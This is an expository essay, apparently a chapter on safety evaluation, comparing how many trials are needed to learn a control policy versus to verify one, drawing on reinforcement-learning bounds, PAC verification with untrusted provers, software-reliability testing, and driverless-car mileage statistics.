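A list of possible plants can also be infinite, for example if the scale in the cooling system might have any thickness between zero and ten millimetres. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between the values that any one policy has in them, after any history. An ε-cover is a set of groups that together contain every environment, with the members of each group at most about ε apart. If finitely many groups suffice, the learner can test and discard whole groups, much as MERL discards single models. The bound is then the same as for a finite list, except that N is the number of groups and the guarantee is for 2ε-optimal behaviour.

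If 50 groups cover the possible thicknesses, testing takes about as many samples as it would for 50 models. Each additional unknown quantity multiplies the number of groups, so seven quantities with 50 groups each give about 780 billion groups. This result relies on compactness, which guarantees a finite cover for every ε.

Sharp thresholds can make it impossible to cover all the possible environments with a finite number of small groups of similar ones. Suppose a reactor explodes above an exact but unknown temperature, and the controller can hold it at any temperature. Two plants whose thresholds differ by a thousandth of a degree are then too different to share a group, because a policy that holds the reactor between the two thresholds destroys one plant and not the other. If the controller can only choose whole degrees, many of these plants become equivalent, and a finite number of groups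 is enough.

If the class of environments is not compact, there may be no finite bound on sample complexity. Consider a plant where one of two settings is right on each shift, and the right setting can follow any pattern a computer program can generate. For any deterministic agent that is itself a program, someone can write an environment that runs a copy of the agent, predicts its next choice, and rewards the other setting. The agent is then wrong on every shift, while a policy that knew the pattern would always be right. No number of past shifts is enough to determine the next correct setting. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that no finite sample-complexity bound holds for all computable environments. Like the bounds for finite MDPs, this is a worst-case result, so an agent may still do well in an ordinary plant.

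### Why practical agents still learn

Agents do learn in some environments where the worst-case bounds seem impractically large. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied 155 environments without randomness, some with tens of millions of states, taken from Atari games and two other common benchmarks. They ran two standard algorithms for five million steps in each environment: PPO, which adjusts a policy directly, and DQN, which learns action values. At least one of the two found an optimal policy in 119 environments. Learning the first 50 steps of the game Freeway, with three actions at each step, could take more than 10²⁵ interactions in the worst case, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

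In 104 of the 155 environments, the best action is the one that leads to the highest average return if the agent acts at random afterwards. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments but only 15 of the other 51.

A simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), exploits the regularity. At each step it tries every sequence of the next k actions, following each with random play to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times per sequence. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. For an episode of T steps with A actions, this takes T²A^k m interactions. Laidlaw and colleagues write the total as T²A^H, where H = k + log_A m for the best choice of k and m. They call H the effective horizon, but it differs from the 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted bounds.

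For Freeway, H is at most 10.2, so the formula gives about 180 million interactions. That is over a hundred times what PPO and DQN needed, but 17 orders of magnitude below the worst case. For a combination lock, H is about the full length of the episode, because random play after a correct setting almost never opens the lock. H is small if every correct action earns a reward, even if the agent receives all those rewards together at the end.

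Across the environments that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the effective-horizon bound and the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. A bound proportional to SA was typically closer to the actual number of steps, within a factor of 20 compared with 31 for the effective-horizon bound. But its correlation was only 0.26, so it was of little use for distinguishing easy environments from hard ones.

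In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the same environments random by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. They tested a version of GORP that uses neural networks to generalise between states. This version succeeded in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN found an optimal policy, and in none of those where both failed.

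These experiments are evidence against the claim that large environments are always hard to learn, but they provide less evidence about which real environments are easy. The benchmarks are games and puzzles that researchers already used to develop learning algorithms, and both algorithms in the first study failed on 36 of the 155. Calculating the effective horizon exactly also requires a complete table of the environment, and nobody has one for a chemical plant. The measure also concerns reward, and if random play almost never meets the conditions for an explosion, the average returns that guide GORP contain almost no information about how to avoid one.

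### What pretraining contributes

An agent that has already learned from other data does not have to search at random. In the lock without a lamp, a controller that picks the right setting with probability 1/2 at each step opens the lock once in 4,096 tries on average. If that probability is 0.9, it needs fewer than four tries on average. Du and colleagues prove a related result for agents that watch an expert. In their setting, simple imitation needs polynomially many samples when the best policy is linear in the features, while learning from rewards alone can need exponentially many.

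Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tested the idea by starting PPO from pretrained policies in 82 of their environments. Some of these policies came from human play and others from similar environments. When they calculated the effective horizon using the pretrained policy instead of random play, it predicted how much pretraining changed the number of samples PPO needed. Most of the older bounds they compared do not depend on the agent's starting policy, so they cannot predict this change.

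Pretraining also helps explain how reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues describe as a cornerstone of fine-tuning, can work on large language models. If a model writes an answer of 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 and gets feedback only at the end on whether the answer is correct, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers. A model starting from random would have almost no chance of finding a correct one. A pretrained model may already give a correct answer once in ten or a hundred attempts, and training can then make correct answers more frequent.

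The benefit depends on how well the earlier data fit the new task. Suppose the controller has a 1/2 chance of choosing correctly at 11 of the 12 steps, but its earlier experience misleads it at the remaining step, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right setting. It then needs about two billion attempts on average to get all 12 steps right. With no experience at that step, choosing at random among the ten settings, it would need about 20,000.

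## Learning a good policy and checking a given one

In the lock without a lamp, a controller with no prior information needs half a trillion tries on average to find the right 12 settings. An engineer who is given the settings needs one try to check whether they work. Testers are usually in the engineer's position, because they receive a finished policy and don't have to repeat the search that produced it. How many tries this saves them depends on what they want to claim about the policy.

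### Estimating the average return of one policy

Suppose the plant's controller has stopped learning and every shift starts afresh. A tester runs n shifts and averages their output, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, call a Monte Carlo estimate. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance that such an average is far from the true mean. For n independent trials with returns between 0 and H,

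P(|average − true mean| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/H²)

The tester wants the right-hand side to be at most δ. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≥ (H²/2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

For the plant, H is 100. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 5,000 and the logarithm is 3.69, so about 18,400 shifts are enough.

Neither S nor A appears in the formula, because the inequality requires only that the returns are independent and lie in a known range. A plant with 10²⁰ states, or with hidden states, still produces one output figure per shift. With the same H, ε and δ, the lower bound for learning was about 90 million shifts for a plant with 10,000 states, nearly 5,000 times the 18,400 needed for checking, and it grows in proportion to the number of states. Checking is still slow on real equipment, since 18,400 shifts would take one plant almost 17 years, or a hundred plants about two months.

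The dependence on the horizon does carry over from learning to checking. Each of the two plants that Chen and colleagues use has only one action, so a learner has nothing to decide. Estimating a plant's value to within one unit is therefore as hard for a tester as for a learner.

Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for a controller whose shifts produce either nothing or 100 units, half the time each. Measuring such a controller takes about 9,600 shifts, so the formula overstates the worst case by only a factor of two. Most controllers are steadier, and if the tester knows that the output has a standard deviation of 5 units, Bernstein's inequality reduces the number to about 430 shifts. But if an explosion counts as a loss of a million units, the range H grows to about a million, and Hoeffding's formula gives 1.8 trillion shifts for the same accuracy of one unit.

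Often a tester only has to decide whether the average exceeds a target, say 90 units. If the controller really averages 95, an estimate within 2.5 units settles the matter, which takes about 3,000 shifts. If it really averages 90.1, the same reasoning gives more than seven million. Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a lower bound that depends on the case at hand in this way. Their tester can sample any state and action in a simulator. For very small δ, the expected number of samples is at least log(1/δ)/D, where

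D = min over q of Σ ω(s,a) × KL(p,q)

Here p denotes the true transition probabilities after action a in state s, and q denotes those in an alternative environment where the policy falls on the other side of the target. The tester takes a share ω(s,a) of the samples from that state and action, and the KL divergence measures how quickly samples distinguish p from q. If the correct answer would be the opposite in some very similar environment, D is therefore small and the test is long.

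The algorithm that Ariu and colleagues propose reaches this bound as δ tends to zero. At ordinary confidence levels, the size of the environment matters again, because the algorithm estimates every transition probability separately. Its stopping rule contains a term that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of states. For 10,000 states that term is at least 100 million, while log(1/δ) is about 3 at 95% confidence. A tester can avoid this dependence on the number of states by running the policy for whole shifts and averaging the output.

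### Checking several candidates

The figure of 18,400 applies to a single policy that the developers chose before the test. They might instead retrain the controller after every failed test and submit up to 20 versions. If each test has up to a 5% chance of giving a misleading result and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one misleading result could be as high as 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the tester has to limit the chance for each test to 0.25%, which raises the number of shifts per candidate to about 33,400.

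The tester also needs new shifts for each candidate. Kearns and colleagues point out that runs of one policy may be of little use for evaluating another, since the two may soon choose different actions. Their remedy requires a simulator, which tries every action from the initial state, then every action from each resulting state, and so on. The resulting tree contains a path for any policy. The number of trees needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but with two actions and 100 decisions, a complete tree has more than 10³⁰ nodes.

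In general, picking the best of many policies is expensive. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, restate a lower bound by Krishnamurthy and colleagues for finding a policy within ε of the best in a given set Π. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, there are sets for which the number of trials is at least of order

min(A^H, |Π|, SA)/ε²

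where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The almost matching upper bound includes the obvious method of running each policy about 1/ε² times. With only one policy in the set, the minimum is 1 and the size of the environment drops out.

### Certifying that a policy is near-optimal

Suppose the tests show that the controller averages 70 units a shift. It might still be far from the best possible. In one plant, 70 units is the most any controller can achieve. In another, a particular sequence of 12 start-up settings, which this controller never uses, would raise the output to 100. While this controller is running, the data from the two plants look the same, however many shifts are tested.

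To identify the plant, the tester has to try other start-up sequences, and there are 10¹² of them. Even with only N heating programmes to choose from, certifying that the chosen one is near-optimal takes about N/ε² tries, as many as finding the best one.

Knowing the maximum possible output can make it unnecessary to test alternatives. No shift can produce more than 100 units, so a controller whose expected output is at least 99 units per shift must be within one unit of the best. By Hoeffding's inequality, an observed average of 99.5 or more over about 73,800 shifts supports that conclusion.

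Engineers can also settle for a weaker claim, for example that the new controller produces more than the plant's human operators. If they pair each of the controller's shifts with one of the operators', the average difference over about 73,800 pairs is accurate to within one unit. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) compares how much data claims of different strength require. The data in the paper record outcomes for several types of people, with and without a treatment. An algorithm may abstain, but its chance of giving a wrong answer must be at most δ.

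Finding the best treatment rule is strictly harder than finding a rule that beats treating everyone or no one. The best rule has to be right even for types of people the treatment barely affects, and detecting such small effects takes many samples. Deciding whether any improvement exists is no harder than finding one. Bastani and colleagues prove that it is easier, but their proof covers only the comparison with improvement-finding algorithms that satisfy a monotonicity condition.

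### Checking every input

A tester who measures averages also cannot show that no input fails. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the circuit always gives the same output for the same input, testing every pair would prove that it works, but a million copies, each checking a billion pairs a second, would need about 10¹⁶ years.

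Suppose exactly one pair produces a wrong answer and the tester doesn't know which. If the tester checks n different pairs, the chance of finding the faulty one is n/2¹²⁸. After a year with the million copies, that chance is about one in 10¹⁶. Choosing the pairs in a different order doesn't improve it, because a correct answer for one pair doesn't indicate which of the remaining pairs is faulty.

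Engineers get around this by using what they know about the design. Each bit of the result comes from a sub-circuit that closely resembles its neighbour, so an engineer who understands one sub-circuit can check how the next differs. This inspection can also miss errors. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers for some divisions, and the recall cost the company about $475 million. Intel then turned to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit's design is correct.

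A circuit with one faulty pair can still satisfy other safety claims. If its inputs are random, it will almost never receive that pair, so its average error and failure probability are negligible. The fault matters to someone who needs every answer to be right or expects an opponent to look for the faulty pair.

### From learning bounds to safety

The learning bounds alone do not show that trials cannot certify a controller as safe. They imply that learning near-optimal behaviour takes T interactions, which is more than anyone can run. Even if a safe controller has to be near-optimal, this limits learning such a controller rather than checking a given one.

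But a safe controller does not have to be near-optimal. A controller that never starts the reactor forgoes all 100 units of output but never causes a runaway reaction. Doing nothing is dangerous in other situations, such as when the reactor already holds a hot batch and the cooling weakens. The controller then has to respond correctly, but it still doesn't need to achieve near-optimal output in every other situation.

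Near-optimality can guarantee some safety if the return includes a large enough penalty for explosions. Suppose each explosion subtracts a million units from the return. The idle controller has a return of zero, so the best possible return is at least zero, and any controller within one unit of the best has a return of at least −1. Since its output is at most 100 units, its expected loss from explosions is at most 101 units, which means an explosion occurs in at most about one shift in 10,000. But the argument requires the converse, that every safe controller is near-optimal, and this is false because the idle controller is safe but not near-optimal.

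T is also a worst-case number, so a learner may need far fewer interactions in this plant, and a fast simulator can sometimes provide even T interactions. But even if all these premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because T is the number of interactions needed to find a good policy, and the tester already has a policy to check.

A narrower argument still applies when the tester takes the learner's place. Suppose the tester's assumptions allow for two systems, one that satisfies the safety claim and one that violates it, and that n trials would give the same results for both except with some small probability η. Any rule that approves the safe system with probability 0.95 then approves the unsafe one with probability at least 0.95 − η. If one divider circuit is perfect and another gives the wrong answer for a single pair of inputs, η is about one in 10¹⁶ after a year of testing,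 so a test that nearly always passes the perfect circuit also nearly always passes the faulty one.

This argument uses the two-environment method from the learning bounds, but the number of trials now depends on the claim. If the claim is about average output, thousands of shifts are enough to distinguish the two systems. If it is about near-optimality, the tester has to explore the alternatives, and the bounds for learners are relevant again. If it is about every input, the tester may have to try nearly all of them. The argument shows that trials cannot certify the claim under the tester's assumptions. It doesn't show that the system is unsafe. A further assumption that rules out the unsafe system would remove the obstacle.

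### Checking with help from an untrusted party

A developer who has used a lot of data for training could help the tester, though the tester may not want to trust the developer. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies how useful such help is. In its setting, called PAC verification, a prover proposes a hypothesis, a rule that labels each input 0 or 1, and exchanges messages with a verifier. The verifier can draw a limited number of random labeled examples.

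For the plant, the hypothesis might be an alarm rule that predicts from the sensor readings whether the cooling is about to fail. The verifier wants a rule whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in a known class. If the prover is honest, the verifier must end up with such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover cheats, whatever its strategy and computing power, the verifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, either reject or still end up with such a rule.

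Verification is easy if some rule in the class is known to make no errors, because the verifier only has to measure the proposed rule's error rate. That takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, however complicated the class is. Learning a rule takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Because d can be arbitrarily large, learning can require arbitrarily many times more examples than verifying.

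Without a perfect rule, the verifier has the same problem as the tester with the 70-unit controller. An alarm rule that is wrong 15% of the time might be the best in its class or one of the worst. In some classes, the prover can supply evidence that every rule makes many errors. Suppose each rule sounds the alarm above a different temperature. The prover claims that in 10% of cases the cooling is about to fail although the temperature is below 150°C, and that in another 10% it is fine although the temperature is above 160°C. Every rule is then wrong at least 10% of the time, because it either misses the whole first group or sounds a false alarm for the whole second group. The verifier can check both percentages with a modest number of examples.

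Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate thresholds. The verifier must then check d pairs of percentages, but it only needs to detect whether the prover's list is wrong, not measure every entry accurately. This takes roughly √d examples instead of the d that learning needs. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the error rate may be up to twice the best possible, plus ε.

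Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, remove the factor of two for rules that sound the alarm in any of d temperature ranges. They also prove that for every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples once d is large. The argument uses d inputs that the class can label in every combination. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every rule is wrong half the time, but if they are slightly predictable, the best rule has an error rate of 1/2 − ε. The verifier has to tell these cases apart, which takes at least on the order of √d/ε² examples even with the prover's help.

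Verification therefore reduces the dependence on d from linear to √d at best. For a class with d = 10,000, it might take 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and factors in ε. The honest prover in the protocol for temperature ranges uses a number of examples proportional to d²/ε⁴, which is more than learning alone requires. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class in which verification takes about as many examples as learning, if the verifier may only accept rules from the class itself.

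The conference version, *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023), includes a problem in which an agent picks n of 2n items and loses if a randomly drawn item is not among them. For example, an engineer might stock half of the possible spare parts and hope that the next part to fail is in stock. Choosing well from data alone takes on the order of n/ε² draws, while checking someone else's advice takes about √n/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

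The saving can be greater if the labels are not random. In a protocol from *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), the verifier mixes a few examples whose labels it knows with many unlabelled ones and asks the prover to label them all. The prover cannot tell which are which, so if it mislabels many, it will probably get a known one wrong. The √d lower bound does not apply here because it relies on random labels. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) relates PAC verification to a version of identity testing, the problem of checking whether samples come from a stated distribution.

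### Limits for agents that act in sequence

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using such proofs before activating an AI system. People would rate a sample of hypothetical behaviours, for instance in questionnaires, and a prover would have to convince a verifier that the proposed policy is nearly as good as the best in its class. If the verifier rejected the proof, the developers would never activate the system.

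A policy can meet this standard and still be dangerous, because the best policy in the class may be dangerous too. The required accuracy is another difficulty, because Goldwasser and colleagues call for a minuscule ε. If the number of ratings needed grew as 1/ε², as the sample size does in the classification results, an ε of one in a million would take on the order of 10¹² ratings, even for a simple class.

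The classification results also rely on being able to check every rule in the class against the same labelled example. Sequential problems lack this feature, because a shift run by the plant's controller shows only what happens after the actions that controller chose.

In the start-up procedure, a prover who knows a sequence that raises the output to 100 can reveal it, and the verifier can confirm it by running it. But a prover who claims that no sequence does better than 70 has no comparable evidence to offer. If a better sequence exists, a dishonest prover can send exactly the messages that an honest one would send in a plant without it. The verifier can then detect the deception only by finding the right sequence, and n tries have an n in 10¹² chance of finding it.

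The verifier here must distinguish one plant, where no better sequence exists, from many others, each with a different hidden sequence. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) proves general limits on how much an untrusted prover can help with tasks of this form. The limits often extend to learning problems, because a verifier who solved the learning problem could use the solution to make the distinction.

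### Evaluating a policy from logged data

Engineers may want to estimate how a new controller would perform before letting it run a plant. If the plant has years of records from human operators, the engineers can look for shifts in which the operators happened to do what the controller would have done.

Jia and colleagues describe importance sampling, the standard method for records in which every action was random. The estimate counts only the runs that agree with the policy at every step and multiplies their returns by A^H, since a run agrees with probability 1/A^H. It is correct on average, but its variance is of order A^H. For a start-up procedure with 12 steps and ten settings, only one record in 10¹² agrees with the controller, and for a shift of 100 decisions with ten actions, only one in 10¹⁰⁰ does.

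Operators' records are more useful because operators and the controller often agree. If an operator has a 90% chance of choosing the controller's action at every step, whatever the situation, the two will agree throughout about one shift in 38,000. Collecting 18,400 such shifts would require records of about 700 million shifts. With 99% agreement, more than a third of the shifts would match, and records of about 50,000 shifts would be enough.

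Even a more sophisticated method sometimes needs exponentially many records. Suppose two plants differ only in the output that follows the controller's exact 12-step start-up sequence. Records of random settings look the same for both plants until that sequence appears, so every method needs on the order of 10¹² records to distinguish the plants reliably.

If the state is visible and the Markov condition holds, engineers can combine pieces of different shifts, so they need records of each state-action pair the controller uses rather than a whole shift that matches. With 10,000 states and ten actions, there are at most 100,000 pairs to cover.

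Even then, the least-covered important action can determine how many records they need. Suppose the controller's success depends on one decision, and the tester wants to know whether its choice raises the chance of meeting the output target from 50% to 55%. The tester needs about 100 observations of that choice to begin to distinguish the two rates. If operators made the same choice in one shift out of 1,000, that means about 100,000 recorded shifts. In general, if the choice occurs in a fraction c of the records, the number needed is at least of order 1/(cε²). If it never occurs, no number of records is enough, because the records would be identical whether the choice was harmless or disastrous.

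The actions missing from the data are often the ones that matter most for safety. Competent operators stop heating when they notice that the cooling has weakened, so their records contain little or no information about what would happen if a controller kept heating.

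## Counting trials to bound a rare failure

To estimate how often the plant's controller would cause an explosion, a tester has to run it and count the explosions. The best result is a long series of shifts with none, and the longer the series, the lower the failure probability the tester can claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose each shift ends in an explosion with probability p, independently of the other shifts. The chance that n shifts all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants this chance to be at most δ for any controller at or above the limit, so that a dangerous controller would rarely produce a clean record:

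(1 − p)^n ≤ δ

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the condition becomes

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/p

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the tester needs about 3/p clean trials, a result known as the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the number is 4.6/p. To claim that p is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million clean trials for 95% confidence or 4.6 million for 99%.

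As with average output, the number of trials needed doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows as the allowed failure probability shrinks. Verifying the plant's limit of one explosion in 100,000 shifts requires about 300,000 shifts without an explosion, which would take one plant 274 years and a hundred plants nearly three years.

A better statistical method cannot support a stronger claim from the same 300,000 clean shifts, because a controller with p exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of producing that record.

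Some systems are much quicker to test than a chemical plant. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test set-up that ran a control algorithm through 320 cases per second on one processor core, a speed at which 4.6 million tests take four hours. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England acts only when something goes wrong, so its reliability is expressed as the probability that it fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. Showing with 99% confidence that this probability is below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that engineers carried out such a test.

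### When a trial fails

A failure during the test does not rule out the claim, but it raises the number of trials. The chance of seeing at most one failure in n trials is

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1)

and it falls to 5% when n is about 4.74/p. For a limit of one in a million, a tester who sees one failure therefore needs about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million. With two failures the number is 6.3 million, and with three it is 7.8 million.

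The tester has to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before starting. Suppose the plan is to stop after 3 million clean trials, but the tester sees one failure and extends the test to 4.7 million, passing the system if it doesn't fail again. A system with a failure rate exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. If the true failure probability is half the limit, the system has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is still 26%. A test that runs for 4.7 million trials and allows one failure would reject a system at a tenth of the limit only about 8% of the time, so the extra trials mainly protect the developer from having a good system rejected.

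### From the test to a billion uses

A system with a long clean record can still fail many times if people use it on a large scale. After 100,000 clean trials, the 95% upper limit on p is three in 100,000, which allows 30,000 failures in a billion uses. A system that would fail about 7,000 times in a billion uses has an even chance of completing 100,000 trials without a failure.

To claim with 95% confidence that a billion planned uses will bring fewer than one failure on average, the tester needs 3 billion trials without a failure. An average of one failure still means a 63% chance of at least one. To claim with the same confidence that the chance of any failure in those billion uses is below 5%, the tester needs about 58 billion trials without a failure.

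### Flight software and 10,000 copies

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined this problem for aircraft computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion, and asked whether anyone could establish this by running the system and watching for failures.

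A system that just meets the requirement runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Ten copies running side by side would take 114,000 years to produce a first failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Even 114 years is too short, because the time to a single failure varies so much that it reveals little about the average. In the appendix, Butler and Finelli work out a test that has a 5% chance of rejecting a system that just meets the requirement and about a 1% chance of accepting one that is ten times worse. The test runs until the third failure, which takes 3 × 10¹⁰ hours on average, or 342 years with 10,000 copies. The rule of three gives the same total, since 3 billion ten-hour flights without a failure also add up to 3 × 10¹⁰ hours.

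### Why debugging records do not shorten the test

Developers normally fix the faults that testing reveals, so the failure rate tends to fall from one version to the next. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this decline and uses it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version, which may have had little testing. If the curve were reliable, developers could stop testing after far fewer trials than the rule of three requires.

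Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six stages of debugging. On the fitted curve, the failure probability falls by a factor of about four with each bug removed. A flight system that handles ten inputs per second processes 360,000 in ten hours, so the probability of failure per input must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. According to the curve, A1 reaches this level after 23 bugs are removed.

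But testers have to find the bugs first, and the last ones hardly ever cause a failure. Bug 23 would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs per second, finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even if a system received only one input a minute and tests ran a thousand times faster than normal operation, these times would range from 19 to 66 years.

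These estimates also assume that the curve stays accurate far beyond the data. The last measured version of A1 failed on about one in 1,300 inputs, and the target failure rate is more than a hundred billion times lower.

Littlewood found diminishing returns in every set of debugging data he and his colleagues had analysed. After 6,380 seconds of testing a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Total testing time had therefore risen from about 22 times the estimate to about 70 times.

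Faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Those that cause frequent failures appear early, and fixing them helps a lot. The rest take longer to find, and fixing each one helps less. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

### Combining several versions

Another way to avoid the long test is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If the versions fail independently and each fails once in a million inputs, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million. Testers would only have to establish each version's failure rate, which takes a few million inputs without a failure.

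The calculation depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli note that without this assumption, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Testing the assumption directly would also take too long. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be over 300 times more frequent than if the versions failed independently, but a tester who ran the system for 100 years would have less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing one.

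In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood gives two reasons: programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Several versions are usually still better than one, but how much better is difficult to know.

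### What 271 million driverless miles support

Road traffic involves less extreme probabilities than flight control. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher. By the rule of three, they would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

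Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' death rate is actually 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test needs more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence. The corresponding figures for injuries are 125 million and 161 million miles.

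At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months.

This is enough for strong claims about injuries. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar difference in a smaller sample, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

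The evidence on serious crashes is also strong. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. Three crashes give a 95% upper limit of 2.9 per 100 million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 21. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks the severity of a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report.

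Waymo writes that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, and it does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. With no fatal crashes, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's example. Reaching 1.09 would take 275 million miles without a fatal crash, a total the fleet would have passed in early July at its spring pace. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and three would raise it to about 711 million.

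Even 275 million miles without a death would support only a comparison with the American average for 2013, which covers motorways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo's analysis covers city streets but not motorways, and the company advises against using national averages as a benchmark. A precise estimate of the death rate would require 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet would reach in about 43 years at 50 million miles a quarter.

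Waymo also gathered these miles while carrying paying passengers, so the miles are evidence about how the service has performed since its release. Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before release.

### What a prior belief adds

The 95% in the rule of three means that a system whose failure probability p is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a system that has passed is safe. To calculate that probability, the tester needs a prior, which is a judgement of how likely each value of p was before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test results.

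A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are clean as well is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is almost exactly 1/2. Littlewood cites a 1993 paper he wrote with Strigini for the same result in continuous operation. A system that has run for some number of hours without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 300,000 clean shifts, the plant's controller has a 50% chance of another 300,000 clean shifts, a 91% chance of 30,000 and a 99% chance of 3,000.

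The uniform prior leads to almost the same sample size as the rule of three. The probability that p is below one in 100,000 reaches 95% after about 300,000 clean shifts. But this prior is very pessimistic for a carefully designed system. Before the first trial, it assigns a 50% probability that the controller will blow up the reactor on more than half of its shifts. An engineer with good reason to expect a lower failure rate could fairly argue for a shorter test.

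Nobody can specify a complete prior with much confidence. An engineer might say there is a 90% chance that the controller cannot cause an explosion, but have no view on how the other 10% is spread over the possible values of p. Conservative Bayesian inference takes the part the engineer states as given and spreads the remaining probability in whatever way makes the final claim weakest.

For a limit of one in 100,000, the worst case puts the whole 10% just above the limit, where a dangerous controller has the best chance of passing. The probability that the controller is over the limit after n clean shifts is then

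0.1 × (1 − p)^n/(0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)^n)

with p equal to the limit. It falls to 5% after about 75,000 shifts, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. The prediction for later use improves even more. After any large number of clean shifts, the chance of the same number again is at least 97%, instead of 50% with the uniform prior.

All of this improvement comes from the engineer's 90% belief that explosions are impossible. An engineer who starts at 50% needs about 294,000 clean shifts, so the belief saves almost no testing. If someone stops after 75,000 clean shifts because of a 90% belief that should have been 50%, the worst-case chance that the controller exceeds the limit is 32% instead of 5%. An explosion during the test would refute the belief that explosions are impossible, and the stated prior would provide no further help.

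The 90% therefore needs support from outside the trials. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, mention work that combines test results with evidence that a program is free of faults. Such evidence might come from a mathematical proof, an inspection of the design or the record of similar systems, so a tester who relies on it is no longer using testing alone.

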